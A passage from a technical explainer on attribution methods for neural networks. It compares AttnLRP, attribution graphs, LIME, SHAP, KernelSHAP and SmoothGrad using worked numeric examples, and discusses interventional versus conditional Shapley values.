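The first three rules all reproduce the output but divide the credit in completely different ways. Infinitely many sets of coefficients work here because they only have to give the right output at one point, whereas in a ReLU network they have to do so throughout a linear region, and only one set does. If x1 rises to 3.1, the output rises to 12.4, but the formula with x1 frozen, 3·x2, still gives 12.

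Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also gives the even split. The last row also makes sense as the effect of removing one feature at a time, since setting either feature to zero removes the whole 12. These effects need not add up to the output.

Freezing the attention weights corresponds to one of the first two rows. It assigns all the credit to the values, which carry the information, and none to the queries and keys, which determine where the information comes from.

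### AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the relevance of each product evenly, giving half to the attention weight and half to the value. In the two-token example, the first token's contribution of 3 becomes 1.5 for its weight and 1.5 for its value, and the second token's 2 becomes 1 and 1.

The relevance of the weights then passes back through the softmax to the scores:

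relevance of score i = si · (Ri − Ai · sum of all Rj)

Here si is the score, Ai the attention weight and Ri the relevance that weight received. Suppose the two scores are 1.1 and 0, which produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The first score gets a relevance of 1.1·(1.5 − 0.75·2.5), or about −0.41, and the second gets 0. The first is negative because raising that score shifts weight from the second token, whose value is 8, to the first, whose value is only 4. AttnLRP then divides the −0.41 evenly between the query and the key.

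The values and scores now hold about 2.09 of the original 5. The softmax absorbs the other 2.91 as a kind of bias, so AttnLRP is not strictly complete over the tokens. Achtibat and colleagues defend treating this share as a bias on the grounds that a softmax gives non-zero weights even when every score is zero.

The method still freezes normalisation divisors. Otherwise, the calculation would lose nearly all the relevance at each normalisation layer, as in the RMSNorm example. For image transformers, the researchers also use the γ-rule, and they describe adjusting γ as crucial.

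The AttnLRP researchers tested faithfulness with the same kind of removal test as the DLBacktrace researchers, in which a larger gap is better. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with LLaMa 2 7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, Integrated Gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. On a question-answering task with Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP's top-ranked token was inside the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. With Flan-T5-XL, the results were closer, at 94% for AttnLRP and 91% for CP-LRP.

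Later tests were less one-sided. Arras and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AttnLRP, used sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the two verbs' logits and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens. They also tested ALTI-Logit, which freezes attention weights and normalisation but does not trace relevance back through the feedforward layers between attention layers.

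| Model | AttnLRP | LRP with frozen attention | ALTI-Logit | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.775 | 0.688 | not tested | 0.292 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.705 | 0.738 | 0.867 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.365 |

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method differed between model families. The test also assumes that a model relies on the subject when it picks the right verb, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

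*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the even split gives different attributions depending on the order of multiplication. For x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, the rule gives 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x1·(x2·x3), the rule gives 12, 6 and 6. AttnLRP therefore lacks implementation invariance. The researchers confirmed this with two small attention networks that computed the same function of handwritten digits but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while those of Integrated Gradients matched perfectly.

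They also compared attributions with the effect of masking one token at a time. On short film-review sentences with BERT, the correlation with this effect was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. Freezing attention helped most in the middle and later layers. When they removed tokens cumulatively instead, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short sentences and CP-LRP on the long ones.

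Masking is a demanding test for frozen attention because it changes the attention weights that the method holds fixed. In the two-token example, masking the first token shifts all the weight to the second and raises the output from 5 to 8. The first token's effect is therefore −3 when measured by masking, but frozen attention gives it +3. AttnLRP gives it −0.41, which at least reflects the competition between the tokens, but the BERT results suggest that AttnLRP's softmax rule often adds more error than information.

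Positional encoding, the information about where each token stands in the text, may also need its own share of relevance. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore it and that this breaks the conservation of relevance.

### Attribution graphs

Even a faithful score for each token doesn't show what the model did with that token. Researchers at Anthropic try to show the intermediate steps in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) by drawing an attribution graph for each prompt. The graph's nodes include input tokens, internal features and possible outputs, and each edge shows how much one node contributed to another. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that people can often label, for example as "say a word that starts with D".

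Like Golden, they freeze attention weights and normalisation divisors, but they replace the feedforward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate those layers using features of which only a few are active at once. For a given prompt, each feature's contribution to another is its activity times a fixed weight, so the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input.

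In an 18-layer test model, the imitation with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. To explain a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing amounts back as "error nodes", which makes the outputs match exactly, but nothing in the graph explains these nodes. The two models could also produce the same output through different mechanisms, so the researchers altered features in the original model and checked whether the effects agreed with the graph. The effects generally agreed, with some deviations.

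Attribution graphs explain a prediction only partly from the model alone. Once the transcoder is trained, calculating a graph needs no random samples, but the features depend on the data and settings used in that training. Ameisen and colleagues note that the same steps work with the model's own neurons, which would avoid this dependence, though individual neurons often respond to many unrelated things.

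Freezing attention proved a serious limitation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt about visiting Aunt Sally that ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph showed that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model knew that B was correct.

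To address this, the researchers explain the attention scores separately. Before the softmax, a score is a sum of products, each pairing a feature of the query token with a feature of the key token. The researchers list these pairs by size and do not divide the credit within them. Applied to x1·x2, this method would assign 12 to the pair and avoid choosing between the rows of the table. In the Aunt Sally example, an important feature on "Sally" stood for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed it in the relevant attention calculations, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

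This split explains each attention score but does not directly explain how the softmax weighs the scores against each other, and the features again come from networks trained on data. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits attention scores into contributions from features, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B.

### Training a model to be easier to split

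Another approach is to change the model, as with the bias-free networks. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B with an extra module just before its final layer. The module represents the text as a sum of labelled concepts and a remainder, so every logit splits exactly into their contributions. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

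The exact split covers only the step from concepts to logits. A transformer still computes the concepts from the tokens, so attributing a prediction to the input requires another method. Steerling-8B measures the effect of tokens relative to a masked position, which represents an absent token. Its training inputs included masked tokens that it learned to fill in, so a mask is a less arbitrary reference point than a list of zeros. The measured effects still depend on the choice of reference point.

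## How do LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad build an explanation from many altered inputs?

LIME and KernelSHAP switch parts of the input on and off, run the model on each altered copy, and fit a linear model to the outputs. SmoothGrad averages the network's gradients over noisy copies. Each method involves choosing which copies to make and how much weight to give each one. These choices affect the attribution even when there are enough samples to make random variation negligible.

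### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, describes the input by simplified features that are either present or absent. For text, each feature is a word. For images, it is a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. To make a feature absent, LIME deletes the word or greys out the patch. The algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues then has four steps:

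1. Make altered copies of the input by choosing at random how many features to keep, and then which ones.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors, using at most K features.

The kernel is the rule that turns distances into weights. LIME picks the K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. The coefficients of the fitted model are the attribution.

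In the running example, suppose that "absent" means setting a feature to 1. There are only four possible copies:

| x1 | x2 | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | (2, 2) | 4 |
| present | absent | (2, 1) | 3 |
| absent | present | (1, 2) | 0 |
| absent | absent | (1, 1) | 1 |

No linear formula matches all four outputs. Adding x1 raises the output by 4 if x2 is present but by only 2 if x2 is absent. Adding x2 raises it by 1 if x1 is present and lowers it by 1 otherwise. LIME's coefficient for each feature is a weighted average of its two effects, and the kernel width sets the weights. Using all four copies and the ordinary distance between inputs, the results are:

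| Kernel width | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 3.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 3.12 | 0.12 |
| Very large | 3 | 0 |

A narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the copy with both features absent, so the coefficients approach the effects of removing one feature at a time, which are 4 and 1. A very wide kernel weights all four copies almost equally. LIME's attributions are not always complete. At width 1 they add up to 3.92, although the output rises by 3 from (1, 1) to (2, 2).

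If "absent" means zero instead, the four outputs are 4, 4, 0 and 0. The formula "4 if x1 is present" matches all four, so LIME gives (4, 0) at every width.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees whose workings they knew. They trained these models to classify book and DVD reviews, using at most 10 words for any one review. LIME's explanations, also limited to 10 words, included over 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant features, but the conditions were favourable because the models' inputs were words, like LIME's simplified features. The test also did not measure how much weight each word received.

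"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also describes an experiment with a deliberately bad image classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, stood in snow. In the experiment, 27 graduate students saw the classifier's predictions, first without and then with LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

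LIME can only assign importance to the simplified features. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that no list of image patches can explain. A linear model may also fit the original model poorly even near the input, although LIME can measure and report how poor the fit is.

### How the kernel width can hide a feature

For tables of numbers, such as loan applications, LIME usually divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. It then replaces each feature of a sample with 1 if its value falls in the same bin as the input's, and with 0 otherwise. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what this version of LIME converges to when the model is linear, with coefficients a1, ..., ad.

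They assume that the samples of feature j follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μj and standard deviation s, and that each sample has weight exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width. The weighted samples then also follow a normal distribution, with

centre = (ν²·μj + s²·xj) / (ν² + s²) and variance τ² = ν²·s² / (ν² + s²)

With enough samples, LIME's coefficient for feature j approaches

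βj = −aj · θj / (αj · (1 − αj)), where θj = τ² · (p(q+) − p(q−))

Here q− and q+ are the edges of the bin that contains xj, αj is the weighted share of samples inside it, and p is the density of the weighted distribution. A little algebra gives a more readable version:

βj = aj · (average of feature j inside the bin − average outside it)

A feature that the model ignores has aj = 0 and gets no credit, and the coefficients stabilize with many samples. However, the multiplier in brackets depends on the kernel width and on where xj lies. For f = 10·x1 − 10·x2, Garreau and von Luxburg got coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at width 1, even though both features matter equally to the model. At width 0.53, the coefficient of x2 vanished.

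For example, suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its value is 0.5, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. Widening the kernel moves the centre of the weighted samples from 0.5 towards 0. At a width of about 0.7, the centre reaches the middle of the bin, so the averages inside and outside the bin are equal and LIME's coefficient for the feature is zero, however large aj is. At width 1 the coefficient is 0.13·aj, but at width 0.3 it is −0.27·aj, which has the wrong sign.

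Garreau and von Luxburg measure distances between the sampled inputs, whereas the standard software compares the simplified features, so their exact numbers do not apply to the software. They expect LIME to behave worse on nonlinear models.

The bins cause this problem, because image LIME does not have it. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that for a linear model a patch's coefficient approaches the sum, over its pixels, of

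weight · (pixel value − replacement value)

The kernel width does not appear, but the replacement value matters. The standard software replaces each patch with its average colour, so a patch of uniform colour never changes and gets no credit, even if the model relies on it.

Integrated Gradients gives the same answer as LIME for a linear model if its reference point is the replacement image. Garreau and Mardaoui tested how well this agreement holds for neural networks by comparing the top five patches from each method. Their measure of overlap is 1 if the two lists match and about 0.05 if one of them is random. The overlap fell as the networks became more complex, from 0.99 with one hidden layer to 0.71 with 12 layers and 0.35 for Inception V3, a large image classifier.

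*Green LIME* (2025) notes that there is no agreed way to choose the width. The default for tables is ¾·√n for n features, which *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) considers too wide to be truly local. Indeed, with the kernel above and distances between simplified features, a sample in which every feature has left its bin still gets 41% of the weight of an unaltered one. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) instead uses a width of 0.1 and 200 samples per prediction. Some versions of LIME choose the width automatically. OptiLIME, for example, balances the linear model's fit against the explanation's stability, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). This can prevent a poor fit, but it cannot determine how large a neighbourhood the user wanted to know about.

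### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also treats features as present or absent, but it replaces LIME's adjustable kernel with the Shapley value. Suppose the features arrive one at a time in random order. Each feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it arrives. For a set F of features, the formula is

φi = sum over subsets S without i of [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

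where |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i. The rule for v, called the value function, needs some way to fill in absent features. The examples here use a fixed reference point, while SHAP in practice often averages over background data.

With (1, 1) as the reference point, we can change x1 and x2 to their actual values in two orders. Changing x1 first moves the output from 1 to 3, and then changing x2 moves it to 4. Changing x2 first moves the output from 1 to 0, and then changing x1 moves it to 4. The Shapley values are the average changes, (2 + 4)/2 = 3 for x1 and (1 − 1)/2 = 0 for x2. With zero as the reference point, x1 adds 4 in either order and x2 adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (4, 0).

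The main argument for Shapley values is that no other method has a certain set of properties. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that give each present feature a fixed number and add these numbers to a base value. They require that:

- the total equals the model's output (local accuracy, which amounts to completeness);
- a feature missing from the original input gets zero (missingness);
- if a model changes so that a feature's effect rises or stays the same whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall (consistency).

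"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" adapts a 1985 theorem from game theory to show that only Shapley values meet all three requirements. LIME with its usual kernel does not meet all three, and it failed the first in the running example.

Consistency is a strong requirement. The function 2·x1 gives the same outputs as the network in the running example at all four combinations of 0 and 2. Each feature's effects are therefore the same in both models, and consistency, applied in both directions, requires the same attributions. Shapley values meet this requirement, giving (4, 0) for both. Integrated Gradients from zero gives (4, 0) for 2·x1 but (5, −1) for the network, because it also uses inputs between 0 and 2. Someone who cares about those inputs has a reason to reject consistency. The theorem also leaves the choice of value function open, even for someone who accepts all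 three properties.

Shapley values can also give credit to features that were not used to compute the prediction. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that uses one pair of features when a switch feature is negative and another pair when it is positive. In a smaller version, the output is x1 if the switch is negative and x2 if it is positive. The input being explained has x1 = x2 = 1 and the switch at −1, while the reference point has x1 = x2 = 0 and the switch at 1. The model's output of 1 comes from x1, and changing x2 alone would not affect it. Yet the Shapley values are ½ for x1, ½ for x2 and 0 for the switch.

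This happens because x2 comes before the switch in half of the orders, when the model is still using x2. Amoukou and Brunel regard such credit as a basic flaw, and show that it arises even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. It is a flaw if the explanation is supposed to describe the computation at x. If the explanation is supposed to compare x with the reference point, where the model does use x2, giving x2 some credit is defensible. Giving the switch zero credit is harder to defend, since the switch determines which feature counts. It gets zero only because its positive and negative effects cancel out.

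### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP computes Shapley values by LIME's method, a weighted linear fit. Lundberg and Lee show that the fit returns exactly the Shapley values if it uses every subset, has no penalty for complexity, and gives a copy with k of M features present the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the linear model to match the output exactly at the reference point and at the input. This makes the attributions complete.

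In the running example with reference point (1, 1), the base value must be 1 and the two attributions must add up to 3. The two remaining copies have equal weights, so KernelSHAP minimises (3 − 1 − φ1)² + (0 − 1 − φ2)². Substituting φ2 = 3 − φ1 gives φ1 = 3 and φ2 = 0, as before.

LIME's kernel gives a copy less weight the more features it has lost. The Shapley kernel is not local in this sense. With 10 features, it gives a copy that keeps only one feature a weight of 0.1, the same as a copy that loses only one, while a copy that keeps five gets about 0.0014.

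*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that replacing LIME's kernel with the Shapley kernel substantially changes how the fit credits non-linear effects. A detector studied by Garreau and Mardaoui shows the size of the difference. It outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape covers four patches and removed patches are turned black. With a very wide kernel, LIME gives each patch 1/8. With a very narrow kernel, it gives each patch nearly 1, because removing any one of them switches the detector's output to 0. The Shapley value of each patch is 1/4, and only the Shapley values add up to 1.

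*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) credits Charnes and colleagues with proving in 1988 that a weighted linear fit recovers Shapley values. KernelSHAP's contribution was to use this regression to explain predictions. It usually fits the regression to only a sample of the subsets, and its estimates become exact as the sample grows to include all of them.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad changes every feature slightly instead of removing some of them. With n noisy copies of the input, the attribution is

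SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · sum of the gradients of f at x + noise

The noise added to each feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues proposed adding it because gradients can change rapidly over tiny distances. When they tracked the gradient for one pixel while moving between two images that people could not tell apart, it fluctuated widely. If the gradient depends so heavily on changes people cannot see, its value at a single image may be partly accidental.

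Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. The resulting maps looked cleaner and highlighted objects more clearly than the plain gradient, but the researchers judged them by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels in the original maps might reflect how the network really classifies images, in which case smoothing would remove accurate information.

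In the running example, the average for very many samples has an exact formula, because each unit's slope counts in proportion to how often the unit is on. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 1. At (2, 2) the first unit's sum, 2·x1 − x2, is 2. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, so the sum stays positive with probability 0.814. The second unit's sum is 1, its noise has a standard deviation of √2, and it stays positive with probability 0.760. The average slopes are

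x1: 0.814·2 + 0.760·2 = 3.15

x2: 0.814·(−1) + 0.760·2 = 0.71

Other noise levels give different answers:

| Standard deviation of the noise | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.15 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2.13 | 0.52 |

With noise of 0.1, both units almost always stay on, so SmoothGrad returns the ordinary gradient, (4, 1). As the noise grows, the fraction of the time each unit is on approaches half, and the slopes approach (2, 0.5) regardless of the starting input.

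SmoothGrad can also be understood as the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, because averaging slopes over noisy inputs gives the same result as averaging the network's outputs over noisy inputs and then taking the slope. SmoothGrad therefore explains the blurred network, whose outputs can differ from the real network's. With noise of 1, the blurred network outputs about 4.63 at (2, 2), whereas the real network outputs 4.

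Some noisy inputs may also contain invalid values. A black pixel already has the lowest valid value, so half of its noisy versions fall below it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these samples add noise to the explanation.

SmoothGrad might seem to have little in common with LIME, because one averages gradients and the other fits a line to outputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that a simplified LIME converges to the same answer. This version, C-LIME, adds the same noise to the input as SmoothGrad, weights all samples equally, and fits an ordinary linear model with no present-or-absent features. With unlimited samples, both methods give feature i the value

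covariance of f(a) and ai / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. A result called Stein's lemma says that for normally distributed noise, this ratio equals the average slope. An unweighted linear fit to noisy copies of (2, 2) therefore also gives (3.15, 0.71) when the noise is 1, and (4, 1) when it is 0.1. Access to gradients doesn't change the answer here, only how the method estimates it.

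### One kind of fit, many neighbourhoods

This connection is one case of a framework by Han and colleagues that covers eight methods. Each method fits a linear model g to either the outputs or the slopes of the model being explained, minimizing the average error over its own distribution of altered inputs.

| Method | Altered copies of x | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Noise added, shrinking to nothing | Slopes |
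| SmoothGrad | Noise added | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Noise added | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | All features scaled by one factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled by one factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, weighted by LIME's kernel | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Outputs |
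| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Change in output |

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do not fit the framework because they lack implementation invariance. They can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function, so their explanations are not approximations of the function alone. LRP-0 on a ReLU network is an exception because it equals gradient times input.

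Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem is that a good fit in one neighbourhood means a bad fit in another. To prove it, they find the input where g's error is largest and take the straight line from x to that input as a new neighbourhood. The largest error on this line is at least the smallest worst-case error any linear model could achieve, which is more than zero unless f is linear.

In the running example, g = 4·x1 + x2 − 6 matches the network exactly near (2, 2). At (0, 0), g gives −6 but the network outputs 0, so any neighbourhood of (2, 2) that includes (0, 0) contains a point where g is off by 6.

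The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The proof relies on an input that can be arbitrarily far away, where the model's behaviour may not matter to anyone, so it does not show that two reasonable neighbourhoods must conflict.

In a more practical test, Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, such as its health spending, and explained 100 of its predictions with each method. They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is right. Methods did best when the test altered inputs in roughly the way they do. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when noise was added.

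Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover a linear model's weights when the model is linear. For continuous features, this favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, because the other methods return weight times value. But someone who wants each feature's contribution needs weight times value, as in the example of the two investments. The recommendation therefore helps only those who want to know how sensitive the output is to each feature.

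It also does not determine how wide the noise should be. Noise of 0.1 and noise of 1 both recover a linear model perfectly, yet in the running example they give x2 slopes of 1 and 0.71. Taking more samples would not bring these numbers closer together, because each is the correct average for its own neighbourhood. So the question "why did the network output 4 at (2, 2)?" has no single answer of this kind until someone specifies how far from (2, 2) the explanation should apply.

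## What changes when training data enter the explanation?

With (0, 0) as the only reference point, the Shapley values of the running example were (4, 0). Now suppose we follow SHAP's usual practice and average over background data, here just two points, (0, 0) and (1, 3):

| Features present | Absent ones from (0, 0) | Absent ones from (1, 3) | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | f(0, 0) = 0 | f(1, 3) = 2 | 1 |
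| x1 only | f(2, 0) = 4 | f(2, 3) = 5 | 4.5 |
| x2 only | f(0, 2) = 0 | f(1, 2) = 0 | 0 |
| Both | f(2, 2) = 4 | f(2, 2) = 4 | 4 |

Adding x1 raises the average output by 3.5 when it is added first and by 4 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 3.75. Adding x2 lowers the average output by 1 when it is added first and by 0.5 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is now negative (−0.75), although the network and the input are the same as before.

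Averaging the background points before running the network gives yet another answer. The average is (0.5, 1.5), and using it as the single reference point gives Shapley values of (3.75, 0.25). This matters because people often shrink a large background dataset to a few cluster centres to save time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that compressing the background changes the values being estimated, so calculations with the full and compressed backgrounds may disagree however many samples they use. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) advises researchers to report the baseline with the attribution. It also recommends using an average rather than zero as the baseline for quantities such as density, where zero may be physically impossible.

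### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we know only that someone is two metres tall. We could fill in the weight of any person in the data, including a toddler, or only the weights of people about that tall. These options correspond to two value functions:

interventional: v(S) = E[f(xS, Xrest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]

Here xS holds the known values, X is a random example from the data, Xrest is the part of X that fills in the absent features, and E is the average. The interventional version, which the table above uses, ignores any correlation between known and absent features. It preserves correlations among the absent features because it copies their values together from one example.

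The model f = x1 shows the difference most clearly when x2 is an exact copy of x1. Both features have mean 0 in the data and equal 1 in the input being explained.

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we know only x2, the interventional function still averages over all values of x1 and gives 0. The conditional function gives 1, because x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1. The Shapley values are therefore (1, 0) for the interventional function and (0.5, 0.5) for the conditional one.

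Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. But KernelSHAP assumes that features are independent (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*), so it computes interventional values. Recent releases of TreeSHAP also use the interventional function by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

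### Three experiments

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that each value function suits a different purpose, with interventional values being "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". They compared the two on linear models, where a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the feature's average.

Conditional values spread credit across correlated features. For example, in the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, where every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the interventional values at (1, 1, 1) are 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

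For a more realistic test, the researchers used health-survey data on 25,535 people. Their model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then included body mass index (BMI) in the explanation, although the model did not use it. BMI's interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was nonzero because BMI is correlated with features that the model does use. Including BMI also reduced the conditional credit given to those features. Chen and colleagues say this could help detect bias, since a model can depend on a sensitive feature through correlated features even if the sensitive feature is not an input. They add that a simple correlation analysis could also find these correlated features.

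Interventional values did better in the loan experiment. The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced the values of up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

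That result was close to guaranteed because the model is linear on the log-odds scale, so a feature's interventional value is exactly the change from resetting that feature to its average. Chen and colleagues give essentially the same explanation. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing the others, which may be unrealistic for features such as income and debt.

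In the third experiment, on drug response, the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, plus noise. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. If the lasso picks the wrong gene from a group, conditional values can still assign some importance to the right one.

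However, interventional values did about as well when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation. The experiment therefore supports sharing credit among correlated genes, but not necessarily in the explanation. The researchers were also looking for the genes that drive the response, not for why a model made a particular prediction.

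Correlations can mislead even when the goal is to learn about the world. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that conditional Shapley values can reflect spurious associations in problems with only two features. One source is collider bias, in which unrelated causes of the same effect become correlated once the effect is known. If a floor is wet and either rain or a burst pipe could have wet it, learning that it has not rained makes a burst pipe more likely. The paper's correction requires knowing what causes what, and applying it made some associations disappear or change sign.

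### The objection to crediting unused features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider conditional values a conceptual mistake. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into a program. The real features may influence each other, but the entered numbers affect only the output. To find the effect of one entry, we set it and leave the others alone, which causal theory calls an intervention. This gives the interventional formula, which requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. When f = x1, changing the entry for x2 does not change the output, so x2 should get no credit.

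Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, formalize this as a requirement called Dummy, which says that a feature that never affects the model's output must get zero credit. The usual theorems about Shapley values do not guarantee this, because their requirements apply to the value function v, not to the model f. With conditional averages, v can depend on a feature even if f does not. On data from 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used only three of ten features, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor might conclude from such values that a model uses a feature it ignores.

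Conditional values are also hard to estimate. The most literal method averages the model's output over examples that match the known values exactly. Suppose the data for the running example are (0, 0), (1, 3) and the input itself, (2, 2). The average output is 2. Once we know either x1 = 2 or x2 = 2, only the input matches, so the average rises to 4 and the other feature adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can become known gives each feature 1.

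All features also get equal credit, whatever the model, when every value in the input is unique. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would cause this. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but they found that the attributions then depended on how near the values had to be. Other estimates rely on a model of the data, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that conditional methods inherit that model's errors.

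Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, add that conditional Shapley values depend on which features people choose to explain. For f = x1, x1 gets all the credit if it is the only feature listed, half if the list also includes a copy of it, and a third if the list includes two copies. Two auditors checking the same model for fairness could therefore give a sensitive feature different amounts of credit if only one of them also included a perfect proxy for it.

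Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, try to keep both kinds of information by splitting each conditional value into the feature's direct effect on the output and its effect through correlated features. In the copy example, the 0.5 for x1 is entirely direct and the 0.5 for x2 comes entirely from the correlation.

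They illustrate the need for both parts with two uses of the model f = x1. In court, x1 is whether a defendant has reoffended and x2 is race. They argue that the explanation should credit only x1, to show that the model does not use race. In a hospital, x1 is a high heart rate and x2 is obesity. They think obesity deserves credit in this case, because losing weight might lower the patient's heart rate and therefore the predicted risk of a heart attack.

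Neither case is so clear. A defendant might well want to know that a criminal record partly stands in for race. A correlation between obesity and heart rate does not show that losing weight would help. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive, but say they are often unknown.

### The objection to impossible inputs

Interventional values have the opposite problem, because they require the model's output for mixtures of real examples, such as a two-metre person with a toddler's weight. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model has three features, and x3 is always the product of x1 and x2. If we keep x1 and x2 but copy x3 from another example, x3 will almost certainly no longer equal their product. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may have little relevance to a real prediction.

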